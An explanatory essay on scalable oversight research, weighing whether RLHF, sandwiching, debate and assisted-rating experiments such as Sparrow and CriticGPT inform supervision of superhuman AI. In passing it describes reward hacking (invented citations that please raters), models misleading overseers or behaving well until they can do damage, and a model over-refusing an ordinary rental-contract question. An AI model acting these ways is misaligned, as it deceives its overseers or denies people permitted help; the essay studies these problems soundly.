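# Whether oversight experiments on current chat models tell us about supervising superhuman systems

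## What is scalable oversight, and which experiments are in dispute?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their overseer on the task. The overseer is the person or model whose judgement developers use to train or check the system, often a paid rater. Researchers also use the term for proposed methods, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

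These methods are awkward to test. Researchers have to test a method for supervising work that people cannot check on work that somebody can check, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had worked. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify any method for it. Suppose an overseer trains a system with a promising new method and the system then does something that looks wrong. The method may have failed, or the system may have detected something that the overseer missed, and the overseer has no obvious way to tell which.

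Researchers experiment on chat models whose work people can still mostly check, and hope that the lessons will hold for a superhuman system, meaning one whose work on a task no available person can reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) conceded that scalable oversight techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome for the systems of the time. Critics go further and call much of this research ordinary product work. The disagreement is partly due to a change in what "scalable oversight" means.

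### Judgements that cost too much, and judgements nobody can make

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents scalable oversight as a problem of limited time and money. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers care about something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can do well on that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug.

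They proposed using the labour-intensive judgement rarely and a quicker substitute often. In one version, a learning agent is scored on all its episodes but sees its reward in only a small fraction of them. As a simple experiment, they suggested showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes and checking whether the agent still learns nearly as fast. All of this assumes that the right judgement exists and that somebody can produce it with enough effort.

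Bowman and colleagues wanted supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human level, including when a model knows things its overseers do not or is actively misleading them. More time for inspection does not help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges within scalable oversight. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) leaves cost out of its definition and describes the problem as supervising systems more intelligent than humans.

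Collecting more ratings, or cheaper ones, helps with the 2016 problem. If raters make random errors, averaging many ratings removes most of the error. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that raters can also share a mistake. If a wrong answer looks right to nearly everyone, more ratings will not correct it. The dispute is about this harder problem, though work on cheaper ways to gather labels can still accurately be called scalable oversight in the 2016 sense.

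### Where ordinary training relies on the rater

The standard method for turning a language model into a chat assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, so that it can give any new answer a score.
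3. Developers train the chat model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly with the reward model.

Every step after step 1 depends on the human judgments made there being right. The reward model learns to predict people's preferences, including their mistakes. Training then pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a confident answer with an invented citation to an honest "I don't know", the chat model will learn to invent citations. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well with the overseer without doing what the overseer wanted.

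Step 2 already addresses the cost problem, since the reward model can score millions of answers that no person reads. (Amodei and colleagues had suggested a learned reward predictor like this, among other approaches.) But RLHF does not help when a rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Raters make some mistakes because they are tired, bored or hurried, and some now hand the work to a chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. A different failure occurred in an early RLHF project in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. When they optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries turned repetitive and offensive. They could see the problem, so they added a penalty that kept the model close to human-written summaries.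 If a superhuman system failed in the same way, its bad outputs might look excellent to people.

### Sandwiching: a layperson, a model and a doctor

The post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) describes the Reddit project and proposes the experimental design now called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Yet by default it wrote like a random internet user. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

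Her design puts the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group has to reproduce the more capable group's judgements without their help. Her examples were people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people who speak one language supervising a translator. Bowman and colleagues worked out the medical case. An example question would be whether someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin can use ibuprofen for a sore back.

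The layperson, who is the judge, does not know the answer and is not allowed to consult a clinician or a medical book. He can only work with the model, whose training text contained sound pharmacology alongside outdated research and many false claims stated confidently. He might ask the question in several ways, restart the conversation to see whether the answer changes, ask for arguments against it, and accept only what stays consistent and comes with sensible reasons. He keeps adjusting his method until he is convinced that the model is giving good advice.

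The doctor, who has said nothing so far, now gives the reference answer. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, so he should avoid it unless his own doctor approves it.

The method succeeds if, over many such questions, the layperson accepts advice about as good as the same model gives after careful supervision by doctors, and if his confidence in that advice is justified. His satisfaction is not evidence of success, and a single correct answer is only weak evidence. If his confidence was not justified, the researchers use the doctor's marking to measure how often the method failed and how much harm the failures would have done, then revise the method and start again. They want a method that laypeople can apply correctly at the first attempt, with no doctor to mark the result. It must meet that standard to be useful on tasks where the model outperforms every expert, because nobody can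 fill the doctor's role there.

Cotra acknowledged in an appendix to her post that she was very unsure how that last step would go, once a model beats all humans at some fuzzy task. She started from the assumption that techniques that had worked in sandwiching had a good chance of continuing to work, as long as the experts' knowledge hadn't leaked into them. One commenter on the post was more pessimistic. Business owners who need contracts and lawyers who can write them have been in this position for centuries, the commenter wrote, and an owner who knows law still usually ends up with a better contract.

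Actual experiments tend to simplify the design. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced live experts with multiple-choice questions that had an answer key, and they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. They also revealed the correct answer after each question. By their own account, this removed one of the main difficulties, because participants no longer had to work out for themselves when a method had become reliable. Carro and colleagues observe that most debate experiments also use questions with a ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenter knows independently of the judge. Without one, experimenters could not measure the judge's accuracy.

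### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods, of which debate is the best known. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by sorting tasks into three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks. They can't do the tasks at the next level, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but they can judge the result. At the hardest level, they can't judge an answer because its flaw is too subtle to spot without help. The paper proposes training a second system to point out the flaw.

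In the proposed game, two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to focus on the other's weakest point, so the judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination.

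The argument that a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system this way comes from complexity theory. The judge is represented by a fast procedure H that takes a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. A judge who inspects a single proposed answer x can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning whether some answer passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning whether some answer passes whatever objection y the opponent raises. Each further round adds a quantifier, and with enough rounds and perfect play by the debaters, the same fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

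For example, in a debate about how many primes there are below a billion, one debater, Alice, gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about thirty rounds they are disagreeing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob cannot win.

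Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. Human judges are not fast, reliable procedures, and many arguments do not divide as neatly as a range of numbers. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question in each setting. The full proposal also involves training the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues, among others, use a simpler approximation in which they just instruct existing models to argue.

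Consultancy is the condition that debate is compared with. A single model is assigned one of two candidate answers, sometimes the correct one and sometimes the wrong one, and tries to persuade the judge of it. The judge can question the model, but nobody argues the other side. Experimenters use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a system also makes the best case for its own answer unopposed. If judges do better after debates than after consultancies, the opponent probably helped. But consultancy is a rather harsh stand-in when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, because on many questions an ordinary chat model would be wrong much less often.

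### DeepMind's two teams and the experiments in dispute

The 2022 job advertisement *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* described how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had divided its alignment work. The Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects, some purely conceptual, and judged by abstract argument whether an idea could scale. The Scalable Alignment team ran fewer, larger projects and applied the most promising approaches to the strongest models available. It said it aimed to make highly capable agents do what people want even when people find it hard to know what that is. That meant removing subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour that people would normally miss.

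The plan included giving human supervisors help, for instance from models that cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong. The team did not think this would be enough alone, because a model could decide what to do and then make up a justification. The advertisement also described the team's recent safety papers as steps towards this larger aim. Critics doubt this, focusing on three kinds of experiment.

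One is harmlessness training, in which developers train a chat model to avoid abusive, dangerous or otherwise forbidden answers, as DeepMind did with Sparrow in 2022. It is easy to criticise as scalable oversight research, since most raters can recognise insults without help and any company would want its product to stop producing them. Even so, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) counts a related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), among the main types of scalable oversight, alongside debate and splitting tasks into easier parts. RLAIF is RLHF with a model's ratings in place of people's. Cotra supported work on stopping bad behaviour but found it somewhat less exciting than getting models to surpass the people who train them.

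Assisted rating gives raters help while they judge answers, such as a quotation from a source or a critique written by another model. This is close to what the Scalable Alignment team said it would do, but also close to what a company would do anyway to get better labels. Cotra had faced the same suspicion that her own proposal, sandwiching, was work companies would do anyway. She granted the overlap with commercial incentives, but pointed out that sandwiching makes the job much harder than necessary for someone who only wants a useful model.

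In the remaining kind, the judge experiments, the experimenter deliberately creates a gap in knowledge or ability between the judge and the system. Some experiments hide a text from the judge that the debaters can read. Others show both sides the same material but use a less able judge. *Safetywashing* (2024) names two question sets that researchers commonly use in such work: GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search, and QuALITY, which contains questions about long passages. The charge of product work hardly applies here, because nobody would sell a product that hides the relevant document from its user. The doubt about these experiments is whether an artificial gap, which the experimenter could close by handing over the text, behaves like one that nobody can close.

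## Is training a chat model to be harmless more than product work?

In September 2022, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chat model meant to answer factual questions, look things up when that helped, and avoid abusive or dangerous replies. Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the debate proposal four years earlier, was one of three people supervising the project. Both sides of the dispute over harmlessness training can cite Sparrow, because it came partly from people who wanted to oversee superhuman systems and also looked a lot like the chatbots that companies were about to start selling.

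### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. For their baseline, they put a hand-written sample conversation before each dialogue so that Chinchilla would respond like a polite assistant.

They then wrote 23 short rules in plain English. For example, Sparrow was not to make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. The baseline rarely said anything harmful unless somebody provoked it, so the team couldn't just collect its mistakes and forbid them. They took candidate harms from published research on abusive language and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. Each rule had to make sense on its own, because raters would consider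 one at a time.

Raters did two tasks. In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In adversarial probing, a rater received a single rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and reported whether it did.

Sparrow could also search Google. When the team collected preferences, the rater saw two of the four replies next to a fragment of a web page, usually a few hundred characters long. Asked for the tallest building in the EU, Sparrow named the Varso Tower in Warsaw and showed the sentence from Wikipedia it had used. The rater said whether each reply was plausible and whether the fragment supported it.

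DeepMind trained separate reward models on these judgements. The preference model predicted which reply raters would choose. The rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. The team then trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning on a reward that added the two kinds of score. The training conversations came from a public set of questions, from raters, from another model prompted to ask hostile questions, and from Sparrow talking to itself.

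In the version with the best results, Sparrow also drafted eight replies to each message, four with search results and four without, and the user saw the one with the highest score:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The formula takes the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which limits the effect of a single violation. If all 23 rules are included, and the rule model is 99% sure that a reply breaks one rule and certain that it follows the other 22, this mean falls from 1 to about 0.82. A reply that raters would like moderately more than average could therefore still score higher than an average reply that breaks no rules.

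Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid, and anyone selling a chatbot has to make one too. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that declines every question is harmless but not much use. When they trained a version on the preference score alone, raters liked its replies far more than the baseline's, but it broke the rules more often.

### What Sparrow got right and wrong

When Sparrow cited a source for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the source 78% of the time. Versions of the prompted baseline scored between 61% and 71%. Sparrow's score depends a lot on the questions. On the test questions for GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that also quoted its sources, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54%, similar to GopherCite's 59%.

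A supported answer can still be false, since the web page may be wrong. To roughly estimate accuracy, some members of the team used outside sources to check the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the baseline. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% for the baseline without search. These raters had helped build Sparrow, and the questions were ordinary. They also said it was not challenging to find cases where Sparrow was wrong.

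Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations overall, but training brought no improvement on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The team suspected several causes. They had collected less data on distressing topics, to protect the raters. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules. And Sparrow often found convincing web pages supporting medical advice, or even a stereotype, because its search results included forums.

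The researchers also tested for bias that shows up only across many answers. For example, Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists but still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. They used questions that a model can answer in line with a stereotype or against it, and scored the answers from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in line). After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. On BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10 when the right answer was "I don't know". Much of the BBQ increase seems to have come from the model becoming less willing to say it didn't know. Both increases are small on this scale, but they came from training that included a rule against stereotypes.

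### The case that this is product work

It is hard to find a critic who singles out Sparrow as mere product work. The newsletter article *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* did treat Sparrow as commercially useful. It appeared amid speculation that ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and it presented the Sparrow paper as a sign of how Google might deal with chatbots' offensive and untruthful replies. But the article was meant as news, and perhaps as praise. The best-developed versions of the criticism are about RLHF in general, or other companies.

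Jessica Dai criticized OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, arguing that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". In RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and companies have run focus groups on the same principle for decades. The values that Anthropic trains for (helpful, honest, harmless) are also the main selling point of its chat model, Claude. Dai argued that companies work on values that make a chatbot generally useful, and call this alignment, because those values are easier to specify than ones that would somehow prevent a catastrophe.

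Dai also argued that such training is superficial because it teaches a model to sound good rather than to be good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT produced Mei Ling and Claude produced Mei Chen, both shy, studious and chafing at their parents' expectations. Neither reply contained a slur, but both repeated a stereotype. Two replies are weak evidence by themselves, but DeepMind's own measurements of bias in Sparrow point the same way.

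She found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research were so well suited to building better products. But she did not want the companies to stop, and she did not claim that these methods would never help with concrete harms.

People have also disputed how valuable RLHF is to companies. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against critics who accused him of speeding up AI development by making the systems more profitable. He answered that RLHF wasn't that important to companies' revenue yet, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka replied in the comments that he was very confused by this claim, coming just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3, and he guessed that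 ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had taken off for other reasons: it reached the public directly, it was easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Later in the thread, it emerged that the two disagreed less than it had seemed, because Habryka was counting all investment in AI, a few hundred billion dollars a year. Christiano was prepared to accept an effect of a few per cent on that total.

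The more recent essay *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, agrees with Habryka and extends the accusation to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Its author cites OpenAI's report that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger, and adds that OpenAI had already fine-tuned the larger model on examples. If so, fine-tuning on examples worked much less well than RLHF. The author also recalls that colleagues justified WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the web, as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

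That history gives reason to doubt that Sparrow was more than product work, since it also searched the web, quoted what it found, and had a safety rationale. According to the essay, OpenAI's early RLHF papers differ very little from what someone with unusual foresight who cared only about capabilities would have written.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about commercial value. Christiano himself granted that, as RLHF became more important, it became increasingly certain that somebody would have developed it anyway.

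### Would a company do it anyway, and does it tell us anything?

Critics who call a project product work may mean that a company would have done it without any concern for safety, or that it provides no evidence about supervising superhuman systems. Dai makes something like both criticisms, one when she writes about incentives and the other when she writes about surfaces. They are easy to confuse, but a project can be open to only one of them.

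Suppose a product team trains a customer-service bot and finds that its raters keep rewarding confident, made-up answers over honest admissions that the bot doesn't know. Although the team only wanted fewer complaints, it has learned something about how human overseers fail, and the finding is as informative as it would be if a safety charity had funded the work.

Suppose a charity pays raters to train a chat model never to mention the colour green. No company would do this to improve a product. But any rater can spot the word, so nobody would learn from the project's success how to supervise work that raters can't judge.

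The accusation about incentives is relevant to donors who want to fund research that would otherwise not happen, safety researchers choosing between jobs, and people who think that making AI more profitable is dangerous. It doesn't help anyone work out what the results imply about a more capable system.

Irving said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept and had not released it because of its biases and other flaws. Asked about business applications, he said, "We're not close to there". This is some evidence that Sparrow was not a product in disguise, though companies do plenty of research years before they have something to sell. His comments also leave open what anyone could learn from Sparrow about overseeing a superhuman system.

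Some defenders accept the overlap with product work and say researchers learn through it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* describes building AI assistants as the best way to find out how AI-assisted evaluation works in practice. The researcher Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, objects to the general idea that existential safety work is separate from near-term applications. He was replying to a post by Christiano, and he shared Christiano's worry that if companies present extremely inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who find those chatbots annoying may come to think that alignment means making AI inoffensive.

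### The defence: first steps towards debate

About four months before the Sparrow paper, DeepMind used the job advertisement to announce its plan to build towards debate, and described the team's recent safety papers as steps on the way. This means DeepMind didn't invent the plan afterwards to make a chatbot seem more important. But the claim was about earlier papers, so it can't show that Sparrow in particular was a useful step.

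Glaese and colleagues said they chose conversation as Sparrow's task partly to gain experience and build infrastructure for supervising AI through conversation. Their long-term hypothesis was that an overseer will often need to discuss a judgement with people or AI systems to get it right.

They illustrated this with an exchange between four of the paper's authors. A user had asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend, and then asked for someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow answered that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the first author agreed. Someone else then noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it has no gender.

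These people all knew enough to judge a few lines of chat, but they missed mistakes that they recognised once a colleague pointed them out. Debate is meant to make use of this by having AI systems point out the mistakes. But the example is an anecdote about four researchers, and no AI system took part in the supervision. Glaese and colleagues called the existing evidence on short debates mixed, because AI-written critiques had helped people find flaws in summaries, but in another experiment showing people explanations had not made them more accurate.

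"Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements", the paper that introduced Sparrow, also reached a modest conclusion. It described the work as exploring width, meaning many rules and topics, and left depth, including debate to help people detect violations, to future work.

Christiano's defence of RLHF is similar and draws on his own experience. Around 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They didn't expect anyone to reach the point where the judgements became too hard for people, so they had no interest in what would go wrong then. His more ambitious ideas, like Irving's debate, also rely on AI learning from an expensive overseer, so he couldn't build them until the simple version worked. When Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, he too wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate.

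Christiano also argued that people learn more about how RLHF will eventually fail by building the system and watching it than by debating. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of problems, because it allows experiments in which a model overpowers or misleads its overseer, and because without it people would have many other hacks to try first as fixes. He added that a field that avoids everything useful to companies may end up with nobody who knows how to put a complicated safety method into practice.

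He never claimed that a well-behaved chat model shows that RLHF would work on a superhuman system. He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties, and possibly prove totally unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage. He warned readers to reject any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. Each project needs its own argument that it helps with an important failure.

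The defence explains why somebody worried about superhuman systems might sensibly have built Sparrow, but it doesn't make Sparrow's results evidence about such systems. Building a rating interface, training reward models and learning to run experiments with paid participants prepares a team to test debate, but debate could still fail those tests. *What just happened?* argues that the preparation became an end in itself, and that the engineering on RLHF was immediately decoupled from whatever theoretical merits debate and related methods had. Irving gave that complaint some support in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, when he said that models still couldn't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy decayed.

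### Could raters already see what was wrong?

Christiano wanted more research of several kinds, including training AI to give correct answers when overseers can't easily judge the result and no other feedback exists. DeepMind set a similar standard in its advertisement, where it wanted applicants who cared about present-day harms to be excited about removing even the subtle ones.

Most of Sparrow falls short of that. Glaese and colleagues said their methods were limited to harms that show up in a single example and that raters can detect without significant help. For example, a rater can recognise a threat, or a chatbot's claim to have religious beliefs, without a second AI system.

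Most raters can't tell whether medical advice is sound. Cotra's sandwiching proposal was about getting the best medical advice out of a model despite that, whereas Sparrow's rule was not to give any. A rater can apply this rule without knowing any medicine, since she only has to decide whether the reply counts as advice. The rule is sensible for a company that worries about being sued. It also replaces the question that overseers can't answer with one that they can, so the model's medical knowledge goes unused.

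Raters didn't agree reliably on violations, even recognisable ones. Two raters judged each of about a thousand conversations, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.53 when they considered whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules, taken one at a time, and 0.37 when they considered a single general rule against harmful statements. Specific rules also helped when raters tried to provoke violations. People told to provoke financial advice got it more often than people told to provoke harm in general, even though the general instruction listed financial advice as an example.

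People judge more consistently when they answer narrow questions. This is a finding about overseers, and it may well apply to harder tasks. But somebody has to know which questions to ask. At least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered. All of these involved misinformation or hazardous information, where the rater's knowledge matters more than it does for insults.

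Cited evidence comes closest to helping raters with something they couldn't judge unaided. A rater who doesn't know which building is the tallest in the EU can check Sparrow's answer against the quotation, but she could also have looked it up herself. The quotation saves her a few minutes, so it mainly addresses the older problem of judgements that take too long. It can also mislead her, since Sparrow could find a convincing page for bad advice as well as good, and the team did not investigate whether the sources were trustworthy.

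Adversarial probing is valuable because it finds rare failures. A determined person can find in an afternoon a failure that might occur once in ten thousand ordinary conversations. Christiano's list of worthwhile research included work on very low failure rates. But in Sparrow's case, the person who provoked the reply also decided whether it broke the rule, so probing could only uncover failures that this person recognised. DeepMind had acknowledged in its advertisement that attacking a model to expose its failures requires some other method to define what a failure is.

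The bias results are probably the part of the Sparrow paper most relevant to superhuman systems. The raters couldn't have caught the bias however carefully they worked, because it appeared only as a pattern across many answers. Training on their judgements made it slightly worse, and the researchers noticed only because they had test questions with known answers. Still, any competent analyst with a few thousand of Sparrow's replies could have found the pattern, so the raters missed it because of how DeepMind had divided up the work, not because of a gap in ability.

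### Racist poems

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving used Sparrow to explain why he doubts that good behaviour will spread by itself. The model had become fairly good at not saying horrible racist things, but DeepMind had mostly trained it to answer factual questions. The team then trained it on some poems so that it would be good at poetry too. It still answered factual questions without racism, but it was also "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

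Tom Reed, who was interviewing him, replied that Sparrow was a weak model by later standards. Reed said that a model's ability to generalise is tied to its capability, and that there are principled reasons to think a much more capable model would infer "don't write racist poetry" from "don't be racist" without further instruction.

Irving conceded that generalisation probably does improve as models get better, but said that people shouldn't rely on it as much as they do. He had recently asked Claude Fable, a 2026 model from Anthropic, a mundane question about his rental contract in Berkeley, and it had refused as though he were attempting a cyberattack. Fable and Sparrow both misjudged where a rule stops, though Fable applied a prohibition too widely and Sparrow applied one too narrowly. Irving is more concerned about a shift when AI passes human level, and no current model provides data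 on that.

The poetry story describes one project, was told four years later, and includes no numbers. Reed's reply is plausible, and researchers can test it on current models by training good behaviour in one domain and probing for it in another. Still, the story shows that work a company might do anyway can produce evidence that safety researchers want. Teaching a chatbot to write verse is plainly commercial work, and it exposed a limit on what the earlier training had achieved.

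Anyone who read one of those poems would have known that something was wrong, so this case doesn't show an overseer being outmatched. Irving said that the usual remedy when a model encounters a dramatically new domain is to change the data or the algorithm, and that requires somebody who can tell that the output is bad.

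## Is helping raters judge today's answers scalable oversight?

If raters can't tell that an answer is bad, developers can help them. In assisted rating, the rater sees a quotation, a critique or another model's verdict alongside the answer, and developers train on her ratings as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a rater is judging a short Python function that should open files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". The function checks that the file's path begins with the folder's name, which looks sensible to her, so she is about to give it full marks. But CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, pointed out that someone could get around the check in a similar function by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "safedir2". The rater might not have thought of that, but she can confirm it in a minute.

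The method relies on criticisms being easier to check than to think of. If that remains true for work that people can't judge alone, assisted rating could help supervise it. But any company that sells a coding assistant also wants fewer bugs, and would pay for a tool that let raters judge twice as many answers an hour, even if their verdicts stayed the same.

Three questions help to separate oversight research from cheaper labelling:

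- Does the help make a rater more accurate than both an unaided rater and the model working alone?
- Does it catch errors that the rater would otherwise have endorsed?
- Does it improve as models improve?

If the assisted rater is no better than the model, a developer could use the model's verdicts instead. Requiring the rater to beat the model is a little harsh, though. When nobody trusts the model, a person who can extract what it knows and tell when it is wrong is still useful, even if she never outscores it. Errors that raters endorse matter because RLHF rewards them. The help also has to keep working as models improve, because their mistakes will become harder to spot.

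### Quotations, critiques and planted bugs

DeepMind's GopherCite, introduced six months before Sparrow, gave raters quotations to help them judge its answers. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter language model to answer questions and quote a passage from a web page found through Google. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the passage convinced them that the whole answer was true. The best versions passed both checks on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

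Menick and colleagues wanted to save raters from having to read whole web pages, which is an example of scalable oversight as the problem was defined in 2016. Their main results measure how often raters approved of GopherCite's answers. They did not compare these raters with a group that saw no quotations, so the results do not show whether quotations made raters more accurate.

Three months later, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used examples written by people to train models to summarise some aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. One text was about a quiet king who did all the work himself. A model summarised the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws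 than people who didn't. Other participants wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a known flaw, and people were 50% more likely to find that flaw when they had critiques to read.

Most of the texts were under about 1,500 words, so a careful person could have read them in full and noticed the same flaws. The help seems to have made up for raters' limited attention more than for missing knowledge.

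McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT by RLHF, with contractors rating its critiques of ChatGPT's code. But a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about some code is correct, or whether the critique missed something worse. So the researchers first had contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A contractor who had planted a bug could easily tell whether a critique found it. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

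Planting bugs provides ground truth for open-ended work that has no answer key. But someone has to think of each bug, so contractors can't plant flaws that are beyond their own understanding.

### Do raters add anything to the model?

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed code, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on bugs that earlier raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote much more comprehensive critiques than those who didn't, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

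The contractors did improve the critiques in another way, by removing some of CriticGPT's frequent false bug reports and trivial complaints. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that other trainers preferred the joint critiques to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. So the contractors helped reduce false alarms, but did little or nothing to reduce the number of missed bugs.

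*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a cleaner comparison. It studies whether people and AI can judge better together than either can alone. The paper calls this "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of inputs. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chat model, were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

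The fact-checker also estimated its own confidence by making 50 attempts at each sentence and counting how many agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were more accurate than the fact-checker (71.3% compared with 60.5%). When the researchers used people's verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people also saw the web pages and quotations the fact-checker had found.

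This result meets the condition, since it beats both the unaided rater and the model. But much of the gain came from dividing up the work, and some of the rest may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combination to 90.3%. The correct answers also came from careful human raters, so people could check this work.

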